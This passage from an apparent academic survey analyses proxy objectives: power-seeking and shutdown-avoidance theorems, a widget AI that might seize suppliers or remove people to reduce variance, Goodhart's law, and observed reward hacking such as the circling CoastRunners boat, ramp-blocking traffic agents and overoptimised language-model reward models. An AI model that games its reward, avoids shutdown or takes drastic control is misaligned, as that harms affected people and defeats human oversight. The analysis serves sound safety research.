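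One example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. The test for a control incentive compares the normal click rate with the rate in a hypothetical case, where the user sees the same posts but has the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. For example, the system might normally show political posts, which change the user's opinions and get a click 14 per cent of the time. If the rate would be only 10 per cent in the hypothetical case, then changing opinions is a way to get clicks, even though the objective does not mention opinions and the designers did not want the system to manipulate them.

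A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If this user clicked equally often whatever their opinions, the path would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing from using it. An earlier preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), adds that the incentive may lie in what the agent would lose if it could no longer control X. Neither version requires the agent to have a plan about X. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable.

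The car's decision affects its speed, which affects driving time, so the car has a control incentive on speed. Speed also affects the noise outside, but noise does not affect driving time, so the car has no control incentive on noise. A car that optimises driving time will still make a lot of noise. A designer who checks only for control incentives will therefore miss this damage. The exchange argument identifies it because quiet trades off against speed.

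### Resources and continued operation

Some means help with almost any objective. A car needs energy to get to the airport, and the recommender needs computers. Neither can achieve its objective if somebody switches it off. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligent agents with very different goals would therefore tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. In an older example from Marvin Minsky, a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the planet into computing hardware. Critics have replied that people who worry about this are projecting human drives onto machines.

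Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of the dispute with mathematics. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and a reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's. They define the power of a state s as

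POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the best total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. E averages over a range of possible reward functions, so power is the ability to do well at many different goals. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

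The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, in a specific sense. Any reward function can be shuffled by changing which state gets which reward. An action tends to be optimal if, for any reward function, it is optimal for at least as many of all the possible shuffles as the alternative is. Suppose an agent can turn left and be switched off for good, or turn right and settle in any one of three rooms. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the place where it ends up matters. If the four final places have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent turns right in the other 18.

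Turner and colleagues prove that agents that maximise average reward tend, in this sense, to avoid a final state with no exit and end up in one of the other reachable final states. Designers often represent shutdown by a state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, where ghosts kill the player, avoiding an immediate death is optimal for most shuffles of the reward function, even though most of the shuffled functions look nothing like the game's score. A related result holds at every discount rate, but only in environments where the options that follow one action include a copy of all the options that follow the other.

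The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. They also rely on symmetries that irregular randomness in an environment can break. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to other cases, but leave that to later work. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A larger difficulty, for objectives that name only a few quantities, is that Turner and colleagues' result counts reward functions no designer would write. Shuffling a reward such as −T over the states almost always produces a function that rewards a scattered collection of states with nothing in common. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffles are likelier in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid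 breaking a vase at once, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. But the robot that Amodei and colleagues described, whose reward covers only moving a box, gains by knocking over the vase in its path. A result that is correct for most reward functions can therefore be wrong for the one a designer actually wrote.

For a particular objective, it is safer to check directly whether staying on helps achieve it. A car driving to the airport needs to stay on until it arrives, since it won't get there if someone switches it off on the way. After that, the score for the trip is fixed, and staying on adds nothing to it. A recommender rewarded for every future click never reaches such a point.

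### Modest targets and the control of chance

Theorem 1 assumes a proxy that always rewards more, so a designer might ask for a modest amount instead. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that makes widgets and has five policies to choose from. The conventional method makes 10 widgets, an efficient one makes 15 and an innovative one makes 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world to make widgets yields 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximises the number of widgets would choose to take over the world, but an AI with a target of 15 can apparently use the efficient method.

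The post's objection is that the world is not so predictable. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the objective be −(v − 15)², which is highest at exactly 15. Write m for the average of v under some policy. Then v − 15 = (v − m) + (m − 15), and squaring gives

(v − 15)² = (v − m)² + 2(v − m)(m − 15) + (m − 15)².

Now take the average of each term. The first becomes the variance of v, which measures how widely v spreads around m. The middle term vanishes, because the average of v − m is zero. The last is a constant. So

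E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (m − 15)².

The efficient method makes the second part zero. The AI can still improve its score by reducing the variance, which comes from disturbances to production such as late deliveries, power cuts, strikes and inspectors. The objective names none of these. The post suggests that the AI might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could interfere. The result would be an extremely low variance instead of an extreme number of widgets, and this may be just as unusual.

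An objective must be curved to reward predictability, but it need not be a square. Any smooth objective with a peak at 15 penalises spread around 15. The objective −T is linear in T, so a car that maximises it gains nothing from making a trip more predictable if the average time stays the same. An objective that gives the maximum score to any output from 20 to 30 widgets removes the incentive to reduce variation only if ordinary production never leaves that range. One reader of the post argued that nearly every goal creates some incentive of this kind, since a rival company, state or AI with other goals might take over and spoil the result.

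This does not show that an agent with a modest target will do anything drastic. A thermostat also keeps a number close to a target, but it controls only a boiler. How much the variance term matters depends on what actions are available to the agent and what it risks by taking them. Suppose that the widget factory's output varies around 15 with a standard deviation of 2, so its variance is 4 and its average score is −4. Keeping spare parts in stock reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and raises the average score by 3.75, to −0.25. Taking over the suppliers as well would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 but raise the average score by only another 0.24, to −0.01.

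Suppose also that a failed takeover leads the owners to close the factory, so that v is 0 and the score is −225. The takeover then improves the average score only if its chance of failure is below about 0.1 per cent. For a weak agent, keeping spare parts is clearly the better plan. But only the risk of failure protects the suppliers, because harming them does not lower the score. An agent that was nearly certain to succeed would improve its average score by taking them over, even though success adds only 0.24.

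Marklund and colleagues prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that supports the reassuring half of this reply. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, some proxy leads to better results than today's, however little information the designer gives about the true reward. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer has written one. The limit on capabilities also has to hold for as long as the agent is running.

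## When leaving quantities out does harm, and why naming them all is not enough

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves in Theorem 1 that optimising a proxy pushes competing unnamed quantities to their minimum values. A case against proxies also needs the premise that it is bad for every unnamed quantity to be at its minimum. The paper tries to supply this premise with its compactness condition, which Neth argues is both too weak and too strong.

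### Why compactness is the wrong test

Compactness is too weak because it guarantees a loss only if some unnamed quantity has a low enough floor, and real floors may be high. In Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, a robot that maximises x alone ends with a true utility of about 4.25 if beauty cannot fall below 0. That is a slight improvement if the world started at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, but a considerable loss if it started at (3, 3), where true utility is 6. Compactness holds in both cases because it does not depend on the starting point.

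The condition is also too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. If true utility never drops below −10, every state that satisfies the constraint has a utility of at least −10. The condition ignores floors on the quantities, and reducing a quantity never uses up resources, so the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. The robot behaves as before and still ruins the world that started at (3, 3), but compactness now fails. A proxy can therefore do harm even when utility has a lower limit. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause other problems in decisions under uncertainty.

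### Two balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if some unnamed quantity is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. The robot ends with all the unnamed quantities at their floors (Theorem 1), so it cannot end in any of those states. In the example, true utility is highest when x and y are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Beauty is well above 0 there, so Minimal Balance holds and the robot misses the best outcome wherever it starts.

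A robot that misses the best possible world may still improve the present one, so Actual Balance compares outcomes with the starting state. It holds if some unnamed quantity is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that quantity at its floor is worse than the start. Theorem 1 then implies that true utility eventually falls below its starting level. The condition holds for a start at (3, 3), since no state without beauty scores more than 4.25, and fails for a start at (2, 2). If happiness and beauty start out equal, it holds only when each is above about 2.12.

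Both conditions still hold when the bounded utility function replaces x + y. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how the states are ranked, so neither requires true utility to have meaningful units.

Neth expects Actual Balance to hold because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of papers might gain by accepting slightly less significant ones, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. Similarly, an ordinary car trip to the airport is fairly safe, and a trip with no safety would be worse, however short it was.

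Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the earlier example of the service that ranks posts, true utility is A + B + C + D, the squares of the four attributes sum to at most 100, and the proxy is A + B. If the service starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6, true utility is 16. Optimisation ends with C and D at 0 and true utility at 14.1, so it does harm. But a service with C at 0 and the other three attributes equal could reach 17.3, which is better than the start, so Actual Balance fails for C, and by the same reasoning for D. The condition covers every state where one unnamed quantity is at its floor, although under Theorem 1 optimisation drives all of them to their floors. A weaker version that compared the start only with states where all the unnamed quantities are at their floors would cover this case and still support Neth's conclusion.

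To measure the damage, Neth defines two losses, and these do need units. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state with the highest proxy score, and assume that there is only one such state. Then

ideal proxy loss = max u(s) − u(s*), and

actual proxy loss = u(s₀) − u(s*),

where the maximum is over feasible states. In the example the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), where a negative loss is a gain. The ideal loss is the most that a designer should pay to work out true utility and optimise that instead. If measuring beauty costs 1 unit of utility, it beats using the proxy. If it costs 3, the proxy is better, though a designer who starts at (3, 3) would do better still to leave the world alone.

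### What happens before the long run

Like Theorem 1, the balance conditions concern only where optimisation ends. Neth notes that describing the short run would require stronger assumptions about how the optimiser moves.

In the example, the harm depends on the path the robot takes. Starting from (3, 3), it could first use up the spare resources, which raises happiness to 3.58 and true utility to 6.58, and then gradually trade beauty for happiness. At (4, 2), true utility is back at 6, and the robot has made 1.00 of the 1.25 units of progress that the proxy allows, so nearly all the harm comes from the last quarter of a unit. Theorem 1 also allows a path where the robot lets beauty fall to 0 before doing anything about happiness, which drops true utility to 3 at once.

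Another assumption of the model is that the optimiser causes every change. In practice, other events can keep an unnamed quantity high, or lower it so that the proxy is blamed, and Neth counts this among the reasons a failing proxy is hard to notice. The feasible set may grow as well. If the constraint in the example were 100 instead of 20, a world without beauty would reach a happiness of 6.63, which is better than the starting total of 6. Actual Balance would then fail at (3, 3), even though the robot still destroys all the beauty. Whether someone should accept that depends on whether happiness can replace beauty at a constant rate, as the sum x + y implies.

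### Naming everything with the wrong weights

When the proxy names only one quantity and Minimal Balance fails, leaving out the others does no harm. Some best state then has every unnamed quantity at its minimum, and the optimiser reaches that state by raising the named quantity as far as possible. When the proxy names several quantities, the failure of Minimal Balance doesn't guarantee that the optimiser reaches a best state, because the proxy must also trade the named quantities off against one another correctly.

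Cross and colleagues study this problem in isolation. Their tradeoff proxy names every attribute people care about and, like true utility, increases with each one, but it may trade them off at different rates. Suppose people value f = 2a + b and the agent maximises g = a + 2b, where a and b cannot be negative and a² + b² ≤ 25. On a circle, a weighted sum is highest at the point whose coordinates are in the same proportion as the weights.

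| Objective | Chosen a | Chosen b | Value of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 2a + b | 4.47 | 2.24 | 11.2 |
| g = a + 2b | 2.24 | 4.47 | 8.9 |
| a alone | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| b alone | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Optimising g instead of f reduces true value from 11.2 to 8.9. A proxy that leaves b out does better, with 10. Adding a missing quantity to an objective can therefore make the result worse if the designer gets its weight wrong.

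How bad a tradeoff proxy can be depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible points where no attribute can rise without another falling. Here the frontier is the arc from (5, 0) to (0, 5). Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if it brings the average of f to η or below as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the optimiser and the starting probabilities. Their Theorem 6.1 states that if the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

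The lowest value of f on the arc is 5, at (0, 5), so some tradeoff proxy drives f down to 5. One example is b + a³/100. It names both attributes and always rises with both, but its highest point in the feasible set is (0, 5), where a is 0. No tradeoff proxy can take f down to 0, its value at the origin, because every such proxy pushes the world to the frontier. For a tradeoff proxy to reach the worst feasible value, the feasible set would need a point that, compared with any other point, is higher on some attribute and lower on another. Cross and colleagues consider such shapes possible but not very natural.

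One practical case is an agent that runs a restaurant's kitchen with accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. At least one proxy that rewards both would lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. Wrong weights do no damage, however, if the attributes do not compete. If attributes a and b could each reach 5 independently, the frontier would be the single point (5, 5), and every tradeoff proxy would be highest there.

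An objective can also go wrong by naming something that people value only as a means. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an instrumental state on its way to a terminal goal with a large reward M, then spends a very long time in a common state. The proxy reward matches the true reward everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it is M/20. Suppose M is 100 and each visit to the goal takes up about 1,000 steps. Pursuing the goal then yields about 0.1 per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 5. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays there and never reaches the goal.

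### Agreement almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues find that disaster is still possible if a designer, instead of naming quantities, tests whether the agent's values match people's across many possible states. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, which have four possible settings between them. People give these settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that makes two trains collide, 0. The agent gives the first three the same values but gives the collision a value of 1, so it crashes the trains when it optimises. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and one wrong value is still enough to cause a crash.

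Theorem 5.1 extends the point to continuous worlds, where a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A value function g passes the test if the probability that it differs from the true value function f by more than α, in a randomly drawn state, is below β. For every f, and however small α and β are, some g passes the test and is fully catastrophic. The construction adds a thin spike to f at the state that people consider worst, so that g is highest there. Random tests will almost never hit the spike if it is thin enough, but a strong enough optimiser will find it because it is the maximum.

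Cross and colleagues caution that the theorem shows such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces, which their model does not include.

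Marklund and colleagues assign probabilities to the true reward and the environment, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The first baseline is the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second is the result of expertly optimising a reward function chosen without information, as a superintelligent robot might do if it rearranged the world to suit a random neural network. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent can avoid catastrophe only if its proxy reward contains an impractically large number of bits of information about the true reward.

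This is closer to a claim about likelihood, but it assumes that expertly pursuing a random goal is much worse than behaving randomly. That seems reasonable for an agent that can rearrange the world. It is less obvious for the rewards designers actually write, which are far from random. For those rewards, the disagreement is about how many bits they contain and how many are needed.

### Pairs of rewards that can never conflict

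A designer might hope that improving the score on an incomplete proxy will at least never make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigate when this guarantee is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy gives a higher average score to one and the true reward gives a higher average score to the other, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

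Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but omits the kitchen, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, because switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true score. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much. Skalse and colleagues suggest that omissions in this setting are safe as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing included.

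The guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true score of 1, while one that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails has a true score of 0.5. The proxy that omits only the kitchen scores them 0 and 0.5, which reverses their order.

This holds in general. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same score, then some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. An agent can mix these two policies by choosing between them at random at the start. One such mixture matches any given policy's proxy score, and one matches its true score. If the two mixtures differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, so the rewards would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means that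 both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues extend this argument to policies that do not rely on memory. Their Theorem 1 covers every set of policies that contains an open set, roughly one in which all the action probabilities can vary slightly and independently. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them ranks all the policies as equal. The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, since both sets contain open sets. For a finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, however, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without ranking them all as equal.

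For the car, −T therefore conflicts with the passenger's true utility over some pair of policies, unless the designer restricts the car to a suitable list of ways to drive. But the optimiser may never reach the policies that conflict. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, even ones the agent is unlikely to find, such as a way to solve climate change when it is learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". One way to relax it is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only the policy that is optimal for the proxy with a reference policy.

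### Correlation and Goodhart's law

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with what they want. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the best-known warning about relying on such correlations to Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

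A correlation describes how two quantities vary together across outcomes that have already occurred, but maximisation selects a policy, which may lead to outcomes unlike any of those. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this distinction and adds that it does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build a definition of reward hacking on this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They consider unhackability too demanding, and they also want to exclude proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They therefore start from a base policy, such as the way people drive now, and require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward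 than the base policy does. Like Neth's actual proxy loss, this definition measures harm relative to the status quo, not the best possible result.

In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But optimising average speed leads the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In a pandemic simulation, where the proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions, the true reward fell from −12.26 to −29.57.

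Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

provided that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. Take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen. The same proxy gain is thus good evidence of improvement when the agent has stayed close to ordinary behaviour, and weak evidence when it has not. A version of the traffic agent with a penalty for such departures reached −1,150, better than the human drivers.

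Neth suggests why the correlation breaks. Suppose that people care only about x, but the optimiser maximises y as a proxy because the two usually rise together. Theorem 1 still applies, because its proof does not use true utility. So if x and y compete for resources at the limit, the optimiser pushes x to its minimum. The two may have risen together earlier because resources were not yet scarce.

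The harm from selection also depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how common extreme values are. Suppose that one option in a million has an error so large that it swamps the goal. A search of a thousand options will probably not include one, but a search of a billion will almost certainly end with one being chosen. If the errors are unrelated to the goal, the chosen option will be about average on the goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation goes from helpful to useless and then to harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier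 relative to the goal's.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur where the goal is small, so choosing ever higher values of the measure drives the expected goal towards 0. The car fits this pattern. −T differs from the passenger's true utility by the harm it leaves out, which is close to zero on most trips and enormous on a few, and those few are the trips with very low true utility.

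### Harmless, costly and catastrophic omissions

The table assumes that the proxy weighs the named quantities correctly against one another and that optimisation runs to completion. An omission is harmless if the result is as good as it would be from optimising true utility, costly if it is worse, and catastrophic if true utility can end up far below its starting level. The second to fifth rows also assume the conditions of Theorem 1.

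| Condition | Effect of the omission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser cannot affect the omitted quantity, and its level does not change which named outcomes are better | harmless | queue at airport security |
| Some best state has every omitted quantity at its floor | harmless | true utility x + 2y, constraint x + y ≤ 5, only y named |
| Minimal Balance holds, but the end state is better than the start | costly, though better than doing nothing | beauty omitted, starting at (2, 2) |
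| Actual Balance holds | costly, and worse than doing nothing | beauty omitted, starting at (3, 3) |
| Compactness holds and an omitted quantity has a very low floor | catastrophic | beauty omitted, with a floor of −100 |
| The proxy correlates with true utility only in situations that the optimiser leaves behind | anything from harmless to catastrophic | blocked on-ramps |

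## What trained systems do with quantities their rewards omit

Theorems about proxies usually assume an optimiser that finds the best available outcome or gets arbitrarily close to it, but a trained neural network may do neither. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an agent on a reward, a program runs the agent many times and adjusts its network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training ends when the designer stops it, even if some untried behaviour would score higher. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether such systems treat omitted quantities as the theorems predict.

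### The boat in the lagoon

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case, in which OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep turning in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

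The reward omitted progress round the course, and making progress took time that the boat could spend hitting targets. As expected from the exchange argument, the agent gave up all its progress for a modest gain in points. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race, which may well be true for people who are trying to finish.

DeepMind (2020), another AI company, later described the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for intermediate steps that makes a goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward gives the agent reward for moving to a better position and takes the same amount away for moving back, so a boat that circles gains no net reward. A single example from one game shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is.

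### Nine misspecified rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies by type of error. A misweighted proxy covers the same quantities as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little compared with commuting time. In an ontological error, the proxy uses different quantities to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. In a scope error, the proxy measures a quantity in only part of the world, as when a city monitors speed only on its motorways and pushes congestion onto local streets. Omissions have no category of their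 own. The paper classes a pandemic proxy that ignores political cost as an ontological error, while a scope error omits whatever happens outside the monitored area.

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. Pan and colleagues call these sudden falls phase transitions, because the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively once its network reaches a certain size. The true reward fell for one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the one scope error. This fits the idea that a missing quantity does more harm than a badly weighted one, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to establish it.

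In the traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, as the cars did in the later study by Laidlaw and colleagues. This raised average speed because there are far more cars on the motorway than on the ramp. An ideal optimiser of average speed would block the ramp if that gave the best score, so the theorems described the larger networks better than the smaller ones, which never learned to do this.

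In the pandemic simulation, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the current level of social distancing rules. Its proxy reward counted infections and the severity of the rules, while the true reward also included political cost. Larger networks imposed rules earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average severity of the rules low. This was better policy on the two quantities the proxy named. But it also meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which may cause unrest. Political cost, which the proxy omitted, rose as a side effect of acting early, and the agent had no incentive to limit it.

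In the diabetes case, patients could disagree about which reward is the true one. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment was still more expensive overall. A patient who struggles to pay for insulin might prefer the smaller network's treatment, while a patient with good insurance could reasonably say that the proxy, not the "true" reward, was correct.

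Omitted quantities can also improve. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks usually shot less, which costs points, but they also survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The score went up because survival was a means to both. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anything.)

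Both network size and the precision of the agent's control mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell. They also found that the two rewards usually stayed positively correlated, even in agents whose true reward had dropped.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Developers often train language models on a reward that nobody wrote as a formula. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model on the reward model's scores. Checking the result against human judgement is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its "gold"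 score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of them.

They optimised the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers has moved away from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

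R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at log d = α/β − 1, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

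Noise in the proxy alone would not cause this fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the proxy fails to depend on features that matter. The comparison is plausible, but they measured only the total gold score, not which features got worse.

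Larger proxies and more comparisons made the problem smaller. A larger language model did not make it worse. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks do more damage. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and the worst results in Pan's simulations came when a larger network found a different kind of strategy, such as blocking the ramp.

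*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling up the reward model is not always feasible. The other option is more data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much it helps in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

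The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55, and doubling the data again would add about 3 per cent.

Their theoretical model explains why the returns are so low. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If the true scores of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Let p be the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt, and K the largest divergence the designer allows. Then the gain in true reward is at most

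σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If K is much larger than the logarithm, the extra optimisation cannot help and may do harm. A designer who wants to optimise harder would therefore need exponentially more comparisons.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the comparisons contain errors. Aouad and colleagues also chose the amount of optimisation using the gold score, which a designer normally cannot see. They did not train a language model on the proxies. The proxies missed whatever a small network could not learn from a limited number of comparisons, and nothing was deliberately left out of the reward.

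### Features nobody chose

The designer of the airport car can read the formula −T and see that it contains no term for safety. A learned reward model has no list of terms to check. Its input is the whole text of a prompt and an answer, and its score can depend on any feature of that text. Such a model is about nothing in particular in the naming sense, but it may be about far more things in the dependence sense than anyone intended.

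Length is a common example. If people prefer answers for being informative, and informative answers tend to be long, a reward model trained on those preferences may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues use this example, and in other experiments they had seen optimised models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Flattery could affect the score in a similar way if the people comparing answers liked being flattered.

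Researchers can test for such dependence by changing only one feature of an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, which score answers, includes instructions for a language model to rewrite answers in this way. One is to make an answer vaguer, so that it touches on many aspects of the topic without enough detail about any of them. Another is to write a more precise version that goes deeper into one aspect at about the same length. If the lengths differed, a reward model that preferred the vague answer might only be responding to extra words. This kind of test can detect dependence only on features that researchers have thought to vary.

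Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the problem by splitting the reward for an answer into a true and a spurious part:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

q is the probability that the answer is acceptable, s is a feature that the preference data reward but that does not make answers acceptable, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. This α is unrelated to the one in Gao and colleagues' curves. Training on r while penalising divergence from the original model gives the Boltzmann optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe, with e^(r/λ) as the multiplier. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

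In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and the model can give three answers:

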